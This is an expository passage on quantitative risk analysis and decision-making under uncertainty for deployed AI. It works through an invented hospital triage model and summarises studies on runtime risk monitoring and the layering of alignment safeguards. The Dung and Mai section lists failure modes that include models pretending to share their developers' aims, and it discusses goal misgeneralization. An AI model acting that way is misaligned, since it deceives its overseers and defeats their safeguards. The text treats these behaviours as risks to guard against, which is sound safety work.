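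Paté-Cornell also warns that external events, such as floods, can hit all parts of a system at once, so analysts have to include them explicitly. In AI, Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify risk tend to overlook dependence between events. When an analysis reaches a very small probability by multiplying the failure probabilities of several safeguards, readers should therefore check whether anyone measured how often those safeguards fail together.

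### What dynamic fault trees add

An ordinary fault tree can't represent the order in which things fail. Suppose that the hospital's alarm software and its model each have a 10% chance of failing within a year, at the same constant rate, and that nobody repairs either. The order matters because the alarm software can warn of the model's failure only if it is still working when the model fails. An ordinary AND gate counts both orders and gives a 1% chance that both fail within the year. A dynamic fault tree can use a priority-AND gate, which counts only failures that occur in order from left to right. With the alarm software on the left, this gate gives 0.5%.

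Dynamic trees have other gates for backups and knock-on failures. A spare gate brings in a standby part when the active one fails, and the standby can have a lower failure rate while it is idle. A functional dependency makes one part fail as soon as another does. *One Net Fits All* (2018) treats this as a special case of a dependency that takes effect with a stated probability. The more general form would suit a scanner update that only sometimes spoils the images. Analysts usually solve these trees by converting them into Markov chains or dynamic Bayesian networks, as Grimstad and Morozov explain in *Reinforcement Learning and Graph Neural Networks for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024). A Markov chain describes a system by its states and the rates of moving between them.

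In *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019), Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues used the method with the carmaker BMW to compare designs for self-driving cars. In one design, three copies of the guidance function vote. In another, a simpler safety path takes over when the main path fails. The trees had up to 300 elements, and the software analysed them in minutes. The failure rates are illustrative, and the study covers hardware faults during the design phase, so it does not include errors such as a camera model mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow.

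Two of the study's measures would also be useful for AI systems. The first is the share of failures that occur without the system first becoming degraded. A policy that waits for signs of degradation cannot prevent these failures. The second is how much safer the system becomes if the operator limits how long it may run while degraded.

### From a tree to a Bayesian network

A fault tree calculates from causes to effects. Once a system is running, people usually need to reason the other way, from an alarm to its likely cause. A Bayesian network allows both. It is a graph in which arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend on it directly, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes, called its parents. Multiplying the entries gives the probability of any complete set of values:

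P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = P(V₁ | parents of V₁) × … × P(Vₙ | parents of Vₙ)

To convert a fault tree into a Bayesian network, the analyst turns each event into a variable and each gate into a probability table. The hospital's AND gate becomes a table in which a delay has probability 1 if both failures occur and 0 otherwise. Entries can also fall between 0 and 1. If a radiologist happens to open one in ten unmarked images early, the hospital can enter 0.9 instead of 1.

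The hospital then adds the state of the model, healthy or degraded, which nobody can observe directly. Arrows run from this state to the model's misses and to a weekly alarm that reacts to unusual inputs and predictions. Suppose that 5% of weeks are degraded and that the alarm fires in 80% of degraded weeks and 10% of healthy ones. Of 1,000 weeks, 50 are degraded and 40 of those produce an alarm, while the 950 healthy weeks produce 95. So when the alarm fires, the probability that the model is degraded is:

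P(degraded | alarm) = 40 / (40 + 95) = 29.6%

If the alarm stays silent, the probability falls to 1.2%. The new probability also changes the estimates that depend on it elsewhere in the network. If misses and omissions are independent, the hospital should expect about 0.6 delays a day before it knows whether the alarm has fired, and 1.1 after the alarm fires.

The network can also help distinguish between competing explanations for an alarm. Suppose one week in ten includes a screening drive that brings in unusual patients. A healthy model then sets off the alarm in 55% of screening weeks and 5% of other weeks, which still averages 10%. A degraded model sets it off in 80% of weeks, whether or not there is a drive. If the alarm fires during a drive, the probability of degradation is 7.1%, because the drive is a good explanation by itself. If it fires in a week without one, the probability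 is 45.7%. Checking the hospital calendar is quick and may change the decision.

Combining several signals is just as simple, but the network has to include how they are related. Suppose radiologists overrule the model unusually often in 60% of degraded weeks and 20% of healthy ones. If this signal is independent of the alarm once the state is known, seeing both raises the probability of degradation to 55.8%. If both signals respond to the same change in the scanner's settings, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 29.6%. A network without an arrow for that shared influence would count the same evidence twice.

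The hospital also has to define its evidence precisely. If staff pick one urgent case at random and find that it was delayed, the probability of degradation rises from 5% to 20.8%. If they learn only that at least one case was delayed during the week, it rises only to 5.1%, because even a week without degradation has 3.5 delays on average.

### When to act and what more information is worth

A probability of 29.6% does not settle what the hospital should do. Suppose that it can order a second reading, in which a radiologist checks every routine image the same day, for 20 units a week. An untreated degraded week costs 100 units in harm. If p is the probability of degradation, and the second reading would prevent all of that harm, the hospital should order it when 100p is greater than 20, so when p is above 20%. In general:

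Act if p > cost of acting / loss prevented by acting

| What the hospital knows | P(degraded) | Expected loss without a second reading | Cheaper choice, at 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% | 5 | Wait |
| No alarm | 1.2% | 1.2 | Wait |
| Alarm | 29.6% | 29.6 | Second reading |
| Alarm, with a screening drive | 7.1% | 7.1 | Wait |
| Alarm, without a screening drive | 45.7% | 45.7 | Second reading |

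After an alarm, the second reading stops being worthwhile if the prior (the probability of degradation before the alarm) is below about 3.0%, the false alarm rate is above about 17%, or the second reading prevents less than about 68% of the harm. The prior is the most worrying of these inputs because a hospital that has seen few degraded weeks can hardly tell 3% from 5%.

The rule treats one loss of 1,000 units as equal to ten losses of 100. Paté-Cornell points out that an expected value is not enough for a decision-maker who gives more weight to extreme outcomes. A hospital with that preference would assign a larger loss to the worst cases, so it would act at a lower probability.

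Before deciding, the hospital could also audit the model. Suppose the audit would show with certainty whether the model is degraded. After an alarm, the best choice without the audit is the second reading, which costs 20 units. With the audit, the hospital would need the second reading only in the 29.6% of cases where the model is degraded, so the expected cost falls to 5.9 units. The audit is therefore worth 14.1 units, which is the most the hospital should pay for it. After a silent week, the audit would be worth only 0.9 units, because it would rarely change the decision.

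Real audits are less informative than a perfect one. One day's audit of 90 routine images has about an 18% chance of finding at least one miss if the model is healthy and a 64% chance if it is degraded. After an alarm, an audit that finds nothing lowers the probability of degradation to about 16%, so the hospital would wait. An audit that finds any miss raises the probability well above the threshold. Averaged over both results, this audit is worth about 3 units, roughly a fifth as much as a perfect one.

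An influence diagram represents such a problem as a Bayesian network with added rectangles for decisions and diamonds for costs or benefits. An arrow into a decision marks something the decision-maker will know when choosing. To solve the diagram, the analyst finds the action with the lowest expected cost for each possible state of knowledge, then averages those costs, starting with the last decision if there are several. The value of the audit is the difference in expected cost between the diagram with the arrow from the audit to the decision and the diagram without it. The same comparison gives the value of the alarm. Without the alarm, the hospital never orders a second reading and expects to lose 5 units a week. The alarm lowers the expected cost to 3.7, so the hospital should pay no more than 1.3 units a week to run it.

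### Building anticipated change into the network

So far each week has started from the same 5%, as if the hospital forgot everything on Sunday night. A dynamic Bayesian network repeats the graph for each week and adds an arrow from last week's state to this week's. The table for that arrow holds transition probabilities, such as the chance that a healthy model degrades between one week and the next. If a degraded model stays degraded until someone repairs it, the new prior is:

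This week's prior = last week's probability + (1 − last week's probability) × transition probability

Suppose the transition probability is 2%. If the alarm fired last week and the hospital did not repair the model, the probability of a fault starts this week at 31.0%. A second alarm raises it to 78.3%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to 9.1%. Two alarms in a row are therefore much stronger evidence of a fault than one, provided that they don't share a harmless cause.

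The hospital can also use the transition probability to account for changes it knows are coming. After many silent weeks, the probability of degradation in an ordinary week starts at 2.6%, and an alarm raises it to only 17.4%, just below the threshold. Suppose the hospital plans a scanner update, and 3 of the last 20 updates harmed the model. It can set the transition probability for that week to 15%. An alarm that week raises the probability of degradation to 59.5%, so the hospital should order the second reading. If there is no alarm, the probability is still 3.9%, several times the usual figure for a silent week.

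Such a network accounts only for changes that someone has entered. If nobody tells the analysts about the scanner update, they will interpret an alarm that follows it as they would any other. The one-week cost comparison is also better suited to a second reading, which protects patients only during that week, than to a repair, whose benefits last longer.

*Towards Dependable Autonomous Systems Based on Bayesian Deep Learning Components* (Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work that applied dynamic networks to autonomous aircraft. That work used the uncertainty of the aircraft's perception systems to estimate the level of assurance for the whole system.

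### Systems that estimate risk while running

Several research groups have built systems that update such estimates while a machine operates. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021) tested an early example, *ReSonAte*, on a simulated car and a simulated underwater vehicle. It uses bow-tie diagrams, in which threats on the left lead to a loss of control in the middle and then to consequences on the right, with barriers along the way. The software calculates the expected rate of collisions by multiplying the frequency of each threat by the probability that every barrier in its path fails. These probabilities depend on the current weather, known faults and the output of monitors.

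For the car, the threats were pedestrians and other vehicles. The first barrier was the neural network that drives the car using cameras, and the second was radar-based emergency braking. The team ran 300 simulated scenarios to estimate how well the first barrier works when a camera is blurred or blocked, or when the scene differs from the training data. They then compared the predictions with the collisions in 608 further runs.

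Collisions averaged 0.829 a minute. ReSonAte's changing estimate fitted the results better than a constant rate equal to that average, with a log likelihood of −709.8 against −740.7. (A log likelihood measures how probable a model made the results that occurred, and higher is better.) Hartsell and colleagues call the difference of 30.9 a likelihood ratio, but it is the logarithm of one. Over 608 runs, ReSonAte gave each result about 5% more probability on average. This gain per run is modest, but the constant rate had an advantage because it was calculated from the same runs it was tested on. ReSonAte also overestimated the risk when its predicted rate was above one collision a minute.

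The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs raised the time for each control cycle from 24 to 217 milliseconds. In the underwater test, the estimated chance of a collision rose to 0.25 when a thruster weakened and fell to 0.15 after the vehicle redistributed its thrust. The team had not yet validated those estimates over many runs.

ReSonAte assumes that barriers fail independently once the state is known. This is more realistic than multiplying average failure rates, because the model allows rain to weaken both the cameras and the radar. The estimate would still be too low if the listed conditions left out a common cause of failure.

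*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) deals more directly with a model's own mistakes. In its example, a neural network reads traffic signs in a platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follow a lead vehicle. A monitor called SafeML compares the colours of each new image with those of training images from the class the network predicted. If the difference in any colour channel is statistically significant at the 1% level, SafeML flags the image as unreliable. A Bayesian network combines the flag with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the next vehicle and the quality of its sensors to give probabilities for six safety states.

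Without SafeML, two of three cases with a misread sign still had "fully safe" as their most probable state, at 42.5%. With SafeML, all eight flagged cases had "critical ML failure" as their most probable state, in which the system should switch to a simpler fallback mode. But the neural network had read the sign correctly in two of those eight cases. Arshadizadeh and colleagues consider such false alarms acceptable because the fallback is not disruptive. That may be true of a vehicle that can switch modes with little disruption, but a hospital pays for each unnecessary second reading.

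The sign photographs are real, but the platoon was simulated, and a few hand-picked cases are not enough to estimate an overall detection rate or false alarm rate. Six of the eight flagged cases gave a probability of exactly 54.08% for the critical state and the other two gave 42.49%, although the signs differed. The value depended on whether the vehicle was within the speed limit that the network had read. These percentages therefore reflect the network's probability tables, and the experiment does not test whether 54% of such situations are really critical.

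A third system connects risk to the operational design domain, the range of conditions engineers designed a vehicle for. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) apply the system to a car that parks itself. They start from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and build a fault tree of its causes. They attach measurable conditions to each cause, such as rain above 0.77 cm an hour or visibility below 60 metres, and convert the tree into a Bayesian network. The network also represents how well the training data cover the relevant situations, how uncertain the model is and how thoroughly engineers have tested it. While the car drives, the network uses current weather, lighting and speed as evidence to calculate a confidence score.

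Experts set the first version of the tables, and data from simulations can refine them. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the system in a driving simulator but report no figures for how well the score predicts failures. They also used software to learn the boundaries of safe operation from simulated drives, but the rules they published conflict. For the same lighting, one rule puts any speed above 43.8 km/h outside the domain, while another puts speeds above 56.6 km/h inside it if rainfall is below a set limit. Someone should check learned boundaries like these before a vehicle uses them.

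Together, the three studies provide reasonable evidence that a running system can update its risk estimates quickly. None compares the estimates with failures in real operation, and an organisation would need that comparison before letting an estimate trigger an intervention automatically.

### Where these models help and where they fail

The main practical benefit is that people have to write down their assumptions. When a network shows 0.04, 0.25 and no arrow between them, someone can ask whether subtle cases defeat both safeguards. It is harder to question a manager who says only that the two safeguards make a delay "very unlikely". The network's structure can also be useful when the numbers are rough. For example, the hospital can see from it that an alarm during a screening drive is weaker evidence than an alarm in an ordinary week.

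The most serious weakness is that the graph may omit the true state. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed states, even if none of them explains the evidence. Suppose the hospital observes a pattern that has a probability of 0.1% under a healthy model and 0.2% under a degraded one. The network raises the probability of degradation from 5% to 9.5%, and the hospital waits. But the pattern is improbable under both states, and the real cause may be one the graph omits, such as corrupted images.

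The hospital can partly address this by tracking the probability of the evidence under the whole network and investigating when it is very low. It can also add a "something else" state. If it moves 1% of the prior from the healthy state to this new state and gives the pattern a 5% probability under it, the probability of "something else" rises to about 32%. The 1% and 5% are close to guesses, so the result is more useful as a reason to investigate than as a measurement. Choosing an action when the true state may be missing requires other decision rules. Grimstad and Morozov suggest training neural networks to find missing links and failure modes in fault trees, but they present only a concept, without results.

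The tables are another weak point because they grow quickly. A yes-or-no variable with seven yes-or-no parents needs 128 separate probabilities, and few experts can give that many sensibly. ReSonAte avoids this by estimating the effect of each condition separately and then combining them, which assumes that the conditions are independent once one knows whether the barrier worked. Paté-Cornell advises using experts only for the parts of an analysis in which they have real experience, and consulting several of them. Counts are preferable to expert estimates where they exist. ReSonAte estimates a barrier's failure rate as (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k failures in n trials, so a barrier with no failures in ten trials gets a rate of 1/12 rather than zero.

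Probabilities can also become outdated. Suppose the hospital measured the doctors' 0.25 before it introduced the model. Once doctors know that the model sorts the images, they may mark urgent cases less carefully. If the share they leave unmarked rises to 0.50, delays double to one a day, although the model is as accurate as before. The fault tree still gives 0.5 delays a day until someone measures the share again. Each number in a network therefore needs a date, a source and a person responsible for updating it after any change to the model, the equipment or the way people work. Giving recent data more weight also helps, but each estimate then rests on fewer cases.

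Small samples can leave the decision open even when every number is current. Suppose the alarm's 80% detection rate comes from 8 alarms in 10 degraded weeks. A 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 44% to 97%. At the lower end, the chance of degradation after an alarm is 19%, and the hospital should wait. At the upper end, it is 34%, and the hospital should order the second reading. Before it fixes a policy, the hospital should therefore run the calculation with the whole range, not just the 80% estimate that gives 29.6%.

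## Choosing an action when the probabilities cannot be trusted

The hospital's 20% threshold for ordering a second reading is only as reliable as the probabilities behind it, and the hospital has no measured probability for a fault that nobody has listed. Economists call this situation ambiguity, in which a decision-maker can list the possible states of the world but has no credible probabilities for them. Dominitz and Manski (2025) give "deep uncertainty" as another name for it in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for acting under ambiguity, and the rules can lead to different actions from the same facts.

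### One table and three answers

Suppose the invented hospital chooses one of four actions each week, and the system may be healthy, degraded or affected by a fault nobody foresaw. The first three columns of figures are invented weekly costs, and the rest are calculated from them.

| Action | Healthy | Degraded | Unforeseen fault | Expected cost at 95%, 5%, 0% | Highest cost | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
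| Continue | 0 | 100 | 400 | 5 | 400 | 340 |
| Second reading | 20 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 40 |
| Rollback | 30 | 30 | 400 | 30 | 400 | 340 |
| Suspension | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Rollback does not protect against the unforeseen fault here, because the fault is in the images and the older version of the model reads the same ones. It also costs more than a second reading in every state. Decision theorists call such an action dominated, and almost all of them agree on discarding it.

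Each of the other three actions is best under one rule. If the hospital trusts its probabilities and minimises expected cost, it continues. If it minimises the highest possible cost, a rule that Abraham Wald studied in 1950, it suspends the model. Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's book in 1951, criticised the pessimism of looking only at the worst state and suggested a rule based on regret:

Regret of an action in a state = its cost in that state − the lowest cost of any action in that state

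The lowest costs in the three states are 0, 20 and 60. The second reading therefore has regrets of 20, 0 and 40, while suspension has 60, 40 and 0. Under the minimax regret rule, the hospital chooses the action whose highest regret is lowest, which is the second reading.

The hospital can also work out how likely the unforeseen fault would have to be to change the expected-cost answer. Let q be its probability, and let the healthy and degraded states share the rest in the same 95 to 5 ratio. The expected costs are:

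Continue: 5(1 − q) + 400q

Second reading: 20(1 − q) + 100q

They are equal when q is 15/315, or about 4.8%, which is one week in 21. Above that, the second reading is cheaper. Suspension becomes the cheapest action only when q is above 50%. The hospital therefore needs to know only whether q is above 4.8%, not its exact value. Permanent suspension looks very cautious unless the system is broken more than half the time.

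Both robust rules also depend on what the table includes. Suppose the hospital adds a fourth state, a week of staff shortage, in which a second reading costs 80 and suspension costs 300 because patients wait. Suspension no longer has the lowest maximum cost, so under Wald's rule the hospital now orders the second reading.

Minimax regret has a stranger weakness, because an option the hospital would reject can change its choice among the others. Suppose an outside firm offers to read all the images for 200 a week and refunds 180 if the hospital's system turns out to have an unforeseen fault. The hospital would reject the offer, because the regret from accepting it would be 200 in a healthy week. But the offer reduces the lowest cost in the fault column from 60 to 20, which raises the highest regret of the second reading to 80. The highest regret of suspension stays at 60, so the hospital now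 suspends the model. *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (2024) cites work that derives each of these rules from a different set of natural principles. The principles conflict, so no rule can satisfy all of them.

Researchers have also used minimax regret to train AI systems. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies systems that learn a goal that fits their training but misleads them in new conditions. It treats training as a game in which an adversary sees how the system behaves and then picks the mix of situations with the highest expected regret. The adversary can choose only from situations the designers can generate, so the method leaves out all others, a limitation similar to the table's.

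### Working with a range of probabilities

Staff who can't agree on one value of q may still agree on a range, such as 0 to 10%. One option is to treat each value in the range as a prior and choose the action with the lowest expected cost under the least favourable one. Here that prior is q = 10%, at which the expected cost is 44.5 for continuing, 28 for a second reading and 60 for suspension, so the hospital orders the second reading. Raising the upper limit of the range makes the choice more cautious. The hospital would continue with a limit below 4.8% and suspend with a limit above 50%, as it does under Wald's rule. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) describes a general version, in which the analyst considers every distribution within a chosen distance of a reference model.

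Under a less demanding rule, the hospital discards an action only if another one has a lower expected cost under every prior in the set. The second reading has a lower expected cost than suspension at every q up to 10%, so the hospital discards suspension. Continuing has a lower expected cost than the second reading when q is 0, but a higher one when q is 10%, so both remain. The hospital doesn't get a single answer, but its staff learn that their disagreement matters only if some of them believe q is below 4.8% and others believe it is above.

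*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) uses a set of this kind to decide when a model should overrule a person. The decision-maker knows how the person's judgement relates to the truth, but has only a set of possible relations between the model's judgement and the truth. The rule overrules the person only when that improves the result under every relation in the set. If the true relation is in the set, the rule does no worse on average than the person alone, but it ignores much of what the model could add.

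### How wrong an estimate can be

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory, which measures how much uncertainty a decision can withstand before it fails (*Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty*, 2001). The hospital first sets a limit on its expected weekly cost. For each action, it then finds how far q can rise above its estimate of zero before the expected cost exceeds that limit. The largest such rise is the action's robustness.

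| Limit on expected weekly cost | Continue | Second reading | Suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.5% | Over the limit at q = 0 | Over the limit |
| 30 | 6.3% | 12.5% | Over the limit |
| 60 | 13.9% | 50% | 100% |

The most robust action is continuing if the limit is 15, the second reading if it is 30, and suspension if it is 60. The choice therefore depends on what the organisation needs, which Ben-Haim regards as a strength. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012), he argues that aiming for the best predicted outcome is unreliable when the models may be "grievously wrong", and that aiming for an adequate outcome usually works better.

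In the hospital's case, a simple argument supports him. The second reading stays within a limit of 30 at every q up to 12.5%, and continuing meets that limit only at values of q within this range. The second reading is therefore at least as likely to meet the limit, whatever the true distribution of q. Ben-Haim (2010) calls such results proxy theorems, and they hold only under particular conditions. If several quantities are uncertain, one action may tolerate errors in one quantity while another action tolerates errors in a different one, and this argument then doesn't settle which action is better.

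Critics say that info-gap theory is less new than it seems, because its robustness model is a simple instance of Wald's worst-case rule (*Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, 2009). Ben-Haim replies that the two can lead to different actions. Suppose the hospital is sure that q is at most 10% and wants to keep its expected cost within 15. Under the worst-case rule it orders the second reading, which has a worst-case cost of 28 against 44.5 for continuing, although neither action is sure to meet the limit. Under info-gap it continues, because continuing meets the limit for at least some values of q. But Ben-Haim also accepts that an observer can describe any info-gap choice as a worst-case choice with a suitable range. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) notes a similar correspondence between related methods. In practice, the two approaches differ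 mostly in what the organisation has to supply, which is the largest plausible error for the worst-case rule and the highest tolerable cost for info-gap.

The more damaging criticism is that if the central estimate is a wild guess, the values around it may be far from the truth. Ben-Haim answers that the analysis considers ever larger errors and never assumes the guess is right, though he concedes that a different guess usually changes the decision. The hospital still can't tell whether a robustness of 12.5% is enough unless someone judges which values of q are plausible. But in a passage quoted in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013), Hayes, Barry and colleagues call the theory's appeals to plausibility ad hoc and incompatible with its core premise.

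Machine learning researchers have adopted a related approach, robust satisficing, to avoid the excessive caution of worst-case training. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) finds that the first statistical guarantee for robust satisficing is limited, because a more lenient target weakens the guarantee without any certified gain in robustness.

*Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (Troffaes and Gosling, 2011) compared several rules for choosing how many animals to test in an imported herd of 250 when officials hardly know the infection rate. An infection that slips through costs 10 million units. With Bayesian priors whose mean infection rate ran from 0.02% to 0.16%, the best number of tests rose from 2 to 10. With info-gap limits on tolerable cost from 0.5 million to 4 million units, it rose from 2 to 13. The paper also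 proved that, under fairly general conditions, no other choice beats an info-gap choice under every prior in a suitably chosen set. In this problem, the choice of rule mattered less than the prior or tolerable cost that someone had to supply.

### The argument over an "other" state

Bayesians can object that the hospital needs none of these rules, because it can add an "other" state, give it a probability and minimise expected cost as before. Paté-Cornell points out that probabilities need not come from statistics, since analysts can estimate the probability of an event that has never happened from what they know about the conditions that would cause it. She also argues that an organisation should ignore a rare but grave event only by an explicit decision, and an "other" state in the table forces that decision. Troffaes and Gosling describe a 2009 exercise in which UK government experts did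 put figures on an unnamed danger, estimating that an outbreak of an unknown animal disease could cost anywhere from £0.5 billion to £6 billion.

Critics answer that Bayes' rule cannot update the probability of an unnamed state, because the rule needs the probability of the evidence under each state, and nobody can say how often an unknown fault would produce a given pattern. In the earlier example with a strange pattern, the 32% probability of "something else" depended on a guess that such a fault would produce the pattern 5% of the time. A guess of 0.1% would have lowered that probability to about 1%, and a guess of 50% would have raised it to 83%.

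The critics are right that such a probability measures very little, but the hospital can decide without a precise value. It needs to judge only whether an unknown fault would produce that pattern more than about four times in a thousand. Above that threshold (0.36%), the second reading is cheaper after the pattern appears, at the costs in this section's table.

Expected cost is linear in q, so a prior spread evenly from 0 to 10% leads to the same choice this week as a firm belief in 5%. The width matters later, because a wide prior changes more in response to evidence. The hospital can gather evidence even about faults it has not named, by counting how often unforeseen faults occur. With the estimate (k + 1)/(n + 2), q falls below 4.8% after 20 weeks without an unforeseen fault. Updating on these counts is the best Bayesian reply, although it assumes that staff would notice the fault and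 that next month will resemble the past.

Model averaging, which combines the predictions of several models according to their credibility, accounts for uncertainty about which of the listed models is right. It does not help when every model shares a wrong assumption. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that in climate science, nobody has shown that a model's success on historical data means it will predict the future well. It recommends keeping every credible model and using minimax regret, which means choosing the policy whose largest shortfall from the best option under any of those models is smallest.

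Unknown states are a problem for robust rules too. These rules don't need a probability for the unforeseen fault, but they do need the cost of each action if it occurs, and those costs are also guesses. If a second reading cost 130 in that state instead of 100, its highest regret would be 70, and the hospital would suspend the model under minimax regret. Dominitz and Manski describe two opposite errors in listing states. One is leaving out possibilities because of unfounded beliefs, and the other is including so many that the decision-maker disregards credible information.

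### Plans with triggers fixed in advance

The hospital can change its action later. An adaptive plan states which action to start with, what observation will change it, and what the hospital will do then. Wald's theory covers such plans because it evaluates any rule for choosing an action from data. It does this before the data arrive, using the rule's average result in each state.

Suppose the hospital continues as usual unless the alarm fires, and then orders a second reading. With the alarm rates used earlier, this plan costs 2 units in a healthy week and 36 in a degraded one, or 3.7 on average, compared with 20 for a second reading every week. In a week with an unforeseen fault, the plan's cost depends on how likely the alarm is to fire. It is 370 if that chance is only 10%, as in healthy weeks, and 160 if it is 80%. A permanent second reading has the lower average cost when q is above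 5.7% in the first case and above 21.4% in the second. Triggers that count bad outcomes, whatever their cause, are therefore more useful than triggers tied to a particular fault, though they may fire late.

A plan can also start cautiously and relax later. For example, the hospital might order second readings after every scanner update and stop after 20 weeks without an unforeseen fault. It would resume them at the next update or the first missed case that nobody can explain. A stricter hospital could keep ordering them until the 95% upper bound on q is below 4.8%, which takes 62 weeks. If the model is healthy or degraded in the usual ratio, the 42 extra weeks of second readings would cost 630 units more than continuing without them. Second readings save 300 units in a week with an unforeseen fault, so the extra caution is worthwhile only if the hospital expects about two such weeks in those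 42.

Setting the triggers beforehand matters because people under pressure tend to reinterpret warnings. Paté-Cornell gives the example of the 2010 BP accident in the Gulf of Mexico, which followed several near misses. The crew had hoped that a disaster would not happen on their watch. For advanced AI, Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators compare the results of developers' risk models with tolerance thresholds set in advance. They leave the choice of thresholds to policymakers, and nobody has yet tested the proposal.

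### Protection against faults nobody has named

Some measures limit harm even if nobody identifies the fault. They differ in how well they work when one cause produces many failures at once. A scanner update that corrupts every image is a useful test case for the hospital's measures.

**Exposure caps** limit how much the system can do before a person reviews it. If the model sorts only a quarter of the images, an unforeseen fault costs 100 instead of 400, and handling the other images without the model adds 45, for a total of 145. But the hospital also pays that 45 in weeks without a fault, and it is more than twice the cost of a second reading. A cap is therefore most useful for a new system or one whose output nobody has time to reread.

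Minimax regret gives some support for splitting cases. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* describes Charles Manski's result that, under this rule, a planner choosing between two treatments of uncertain merit should give each to part of the population. If the hospital suspends sorting for a quarter of its images and orders a second reading for the rest, its highest regret falls from 40 to 30, assuming costs scale with the share of images. A cap still works when images are corrupted, provided separate software enforces it. But a cap in each hospital does little if a hundred hospitals use the same model and it fails in all of them on the same day.

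Reversible actions let an organisation act before it understands the problem. For example, it can start second readings now and end them tomorrow, but dismissing the radiologists who would do them is hard to undo. Rolling back the model is also reversible, but it doesn't help if the scanner is faulty, because both versions of the model need sound images. Reversing an action also doesn't help a patient already harmed by a missed finding.

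**A fallback that does not share the model's inputs** passes that test. The doctors who request scans mark 75% of urgent cases as urgent from symptoms, without seeing the image. If corrupted images made the model miss all 50 urgent cases in a day, about 37 would still go to the front of the queue because the doctors had marked them. The fallback helps less with subtle cases, which both the model and the doctors tend to miss despite using different inputs.

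Safety engineers treat this kind of separation as basic. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says that if engineers can give only weak assurance for one component, another part of the system generally has to compensate, such as a guard that checks the component's behaviour while it runs. Nuclear plants have protection systems that keep pressure, temperature and flow within set limits without detailed sensing of the reactor core. Bloomfield and Rushby say that relying on adjustments to the AI model itself is like having a fox guard a henhouse. They also cite the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, a flight-control system whose designers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor. A fallback can also create new hazards, as a fire-suppression system does in an aircraft, so it needs its own analysis.

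**Diverse safeguards** are the hardest to judge, because people easily mistake different methods for independent ones. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the risk of joint failure can depend on whether safeguards fail independently. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if they always failed together. If a single condition that occurs 1% of the time disables all ten, the joint failure rate is at least 1%, and adding more safeguards that the same condition disables cannot bring it below that.

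Dung and Mai then compared seven alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI systems behave as people intend, against seven general failure modes. Three of the techniques fit easily into current training: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three are exposed to the same five failure modes:

- abrupt or extreme gains in capability
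- models that pretend to share their developers' aims
- broad misbehaviour that develops from narrow training
- tasks that are about as hard to check as to perform
- dangerous generalisation from training to new situations

They find the same five failure modes for human feedback alone, so by their analysis adding the other two techniques removes none of them. A better pair would be debate, in which models argue opposing sides before a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal representations of concepts. Their weaknesses mostly differ, though both are vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, as are six of the seven techniques.

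The comparison is based on argument rather than measured failures, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. The text and the summary table are also inconsistent in places. For example, the table lists a technique called iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but according to the text it may be prone to both. A yes-or-no table also can't show how often two techniques would fail on the same occasion. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and the second fails in half of the cases where the first does, adding the second still halves the failure rate to 5%. The analysis is therefore a good reason to look for shared weaknesses before relying on the number of layers, but it does not show that layers are useless. Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some techniques in reserve in case conditions change, which would give an adaptive plan other techniques to switch to.

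**Staged expansion** raises the cap as evidence accumulates. A canary release is one form of this, used for new versions of a model. If the hospital starts with 5% of its images, or 50 a day, six days without a fault put the 95% upper bound on the fault rate per image below 1%. Reaching a bound of 0.1% takes 60 fault-free days. Corrupted images would harm few patients at this stage. But a fault that appears only in winter, or only when the full load slows the software, could go undetected in every early stage and then affect everyone. The hospital also learns slowly about the errors that matter most, because only two or three of the 50 daily images are urgent.

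## Choosing what to measure and how many outcomes to check

A trigger fixed in advance can be no more reliable than the measurement behind it. The invented hospital would most like to know how many urgent images the model misses each day, but somebody has to read images to find out. Other signals take less work to collect and are usually faster, but each misses some failures.

### What each signal can show

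| Signal | Failures it can show | Speed | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input statistics, such as image size, patient age and number of images received | Corrupted or missing data, new equipment, a new mix of patients | Minutes to days | Whether the model's answers are still right |
| Model confidence | Unfamiliar images, more borderline cases | Minutes to days | Mistakes the model makes with high confidence |
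| Output mix, such as the share of images marked urgent | A model that marks too many or too few | Days to weeks | Which images are wrong, or errors that cancel out |
| User overrides | Errors that users notice and correct | Days to weeks | Errors in cases nobody opens, or that users accept |
| Complaints and fault reports | Unexpected problems, including ones on nobody's list | Hours to months | How often failures happen, since many go unreported |
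| Verified outcomes | Wrong answers, whatever the cause | The label delay, plus the time to collect enough cases | The cause, or harm that the label doesn't record |

(For software agents, operators can also check a log of actions.)

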